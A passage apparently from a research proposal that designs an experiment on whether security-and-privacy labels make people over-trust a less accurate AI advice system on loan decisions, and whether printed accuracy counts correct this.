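No published study appears to have compared a security-and-privacy label with and without accuracy figures. Pfeuffer's 2025 label covered only security and privacy, while Erlei and colleagues showed accuracy figures without such a label. In the bacteria experiment summarised by OwnYourAI, participants learned about the system's reliability by using it, not from the certificate.

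An experiment could fill the gap by giving people advice on loan applications whose outcomes the researchers already know. Half the participants would work with a system that is right 95% of the time, and the other half with one that is right 65% of the time. Within each half, the researchers would randomly assign people to one of five groups:

- no label and no figures
- a security-and-privacy label
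- the same label with "accuracy not assessed"
- the same label with accuracy shown as counts
- the counts without a label

Participants would estimate how many of 100 applications the system would judge correctly and say what they thought the auditor had checked. They would then decide 40 cases, first alone and then with the system's advice, and earn money for correct final decisions.

If the ordinary label causes over-trust, people who see it on the weaker system should expect more than 65 correct answers, and more than people who see no label expect. They should also abandon more of their own correct decisions when the system is wrong. If showing the counts solves the problem, it should lower expectations for the weaker system towards 65 without making people ignore the better one. The comparison needs the better system because, with only a weak one, a label that made people distrust everything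 would look like a success.

With about 100 people in each of the ten groups, or 1,000 in all, the study could detect a difference of ten percentage points in relative self-reliance for the weaker system, if individual scores have a standard deviation of about 25 points. In 40 cases, someone who judges 80% correctly alone would be right and the weaker system wrong about 11 times. With the better system this would happen only once or twice, too rarely to measure relative self-reliance, so the researchers would have to compare final decisions instead.

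The researchers could then give participants another 40 cases and tell them after each one whether the system had been right. That would show whether the printed figures still influence people once they can see the system's mistakes.
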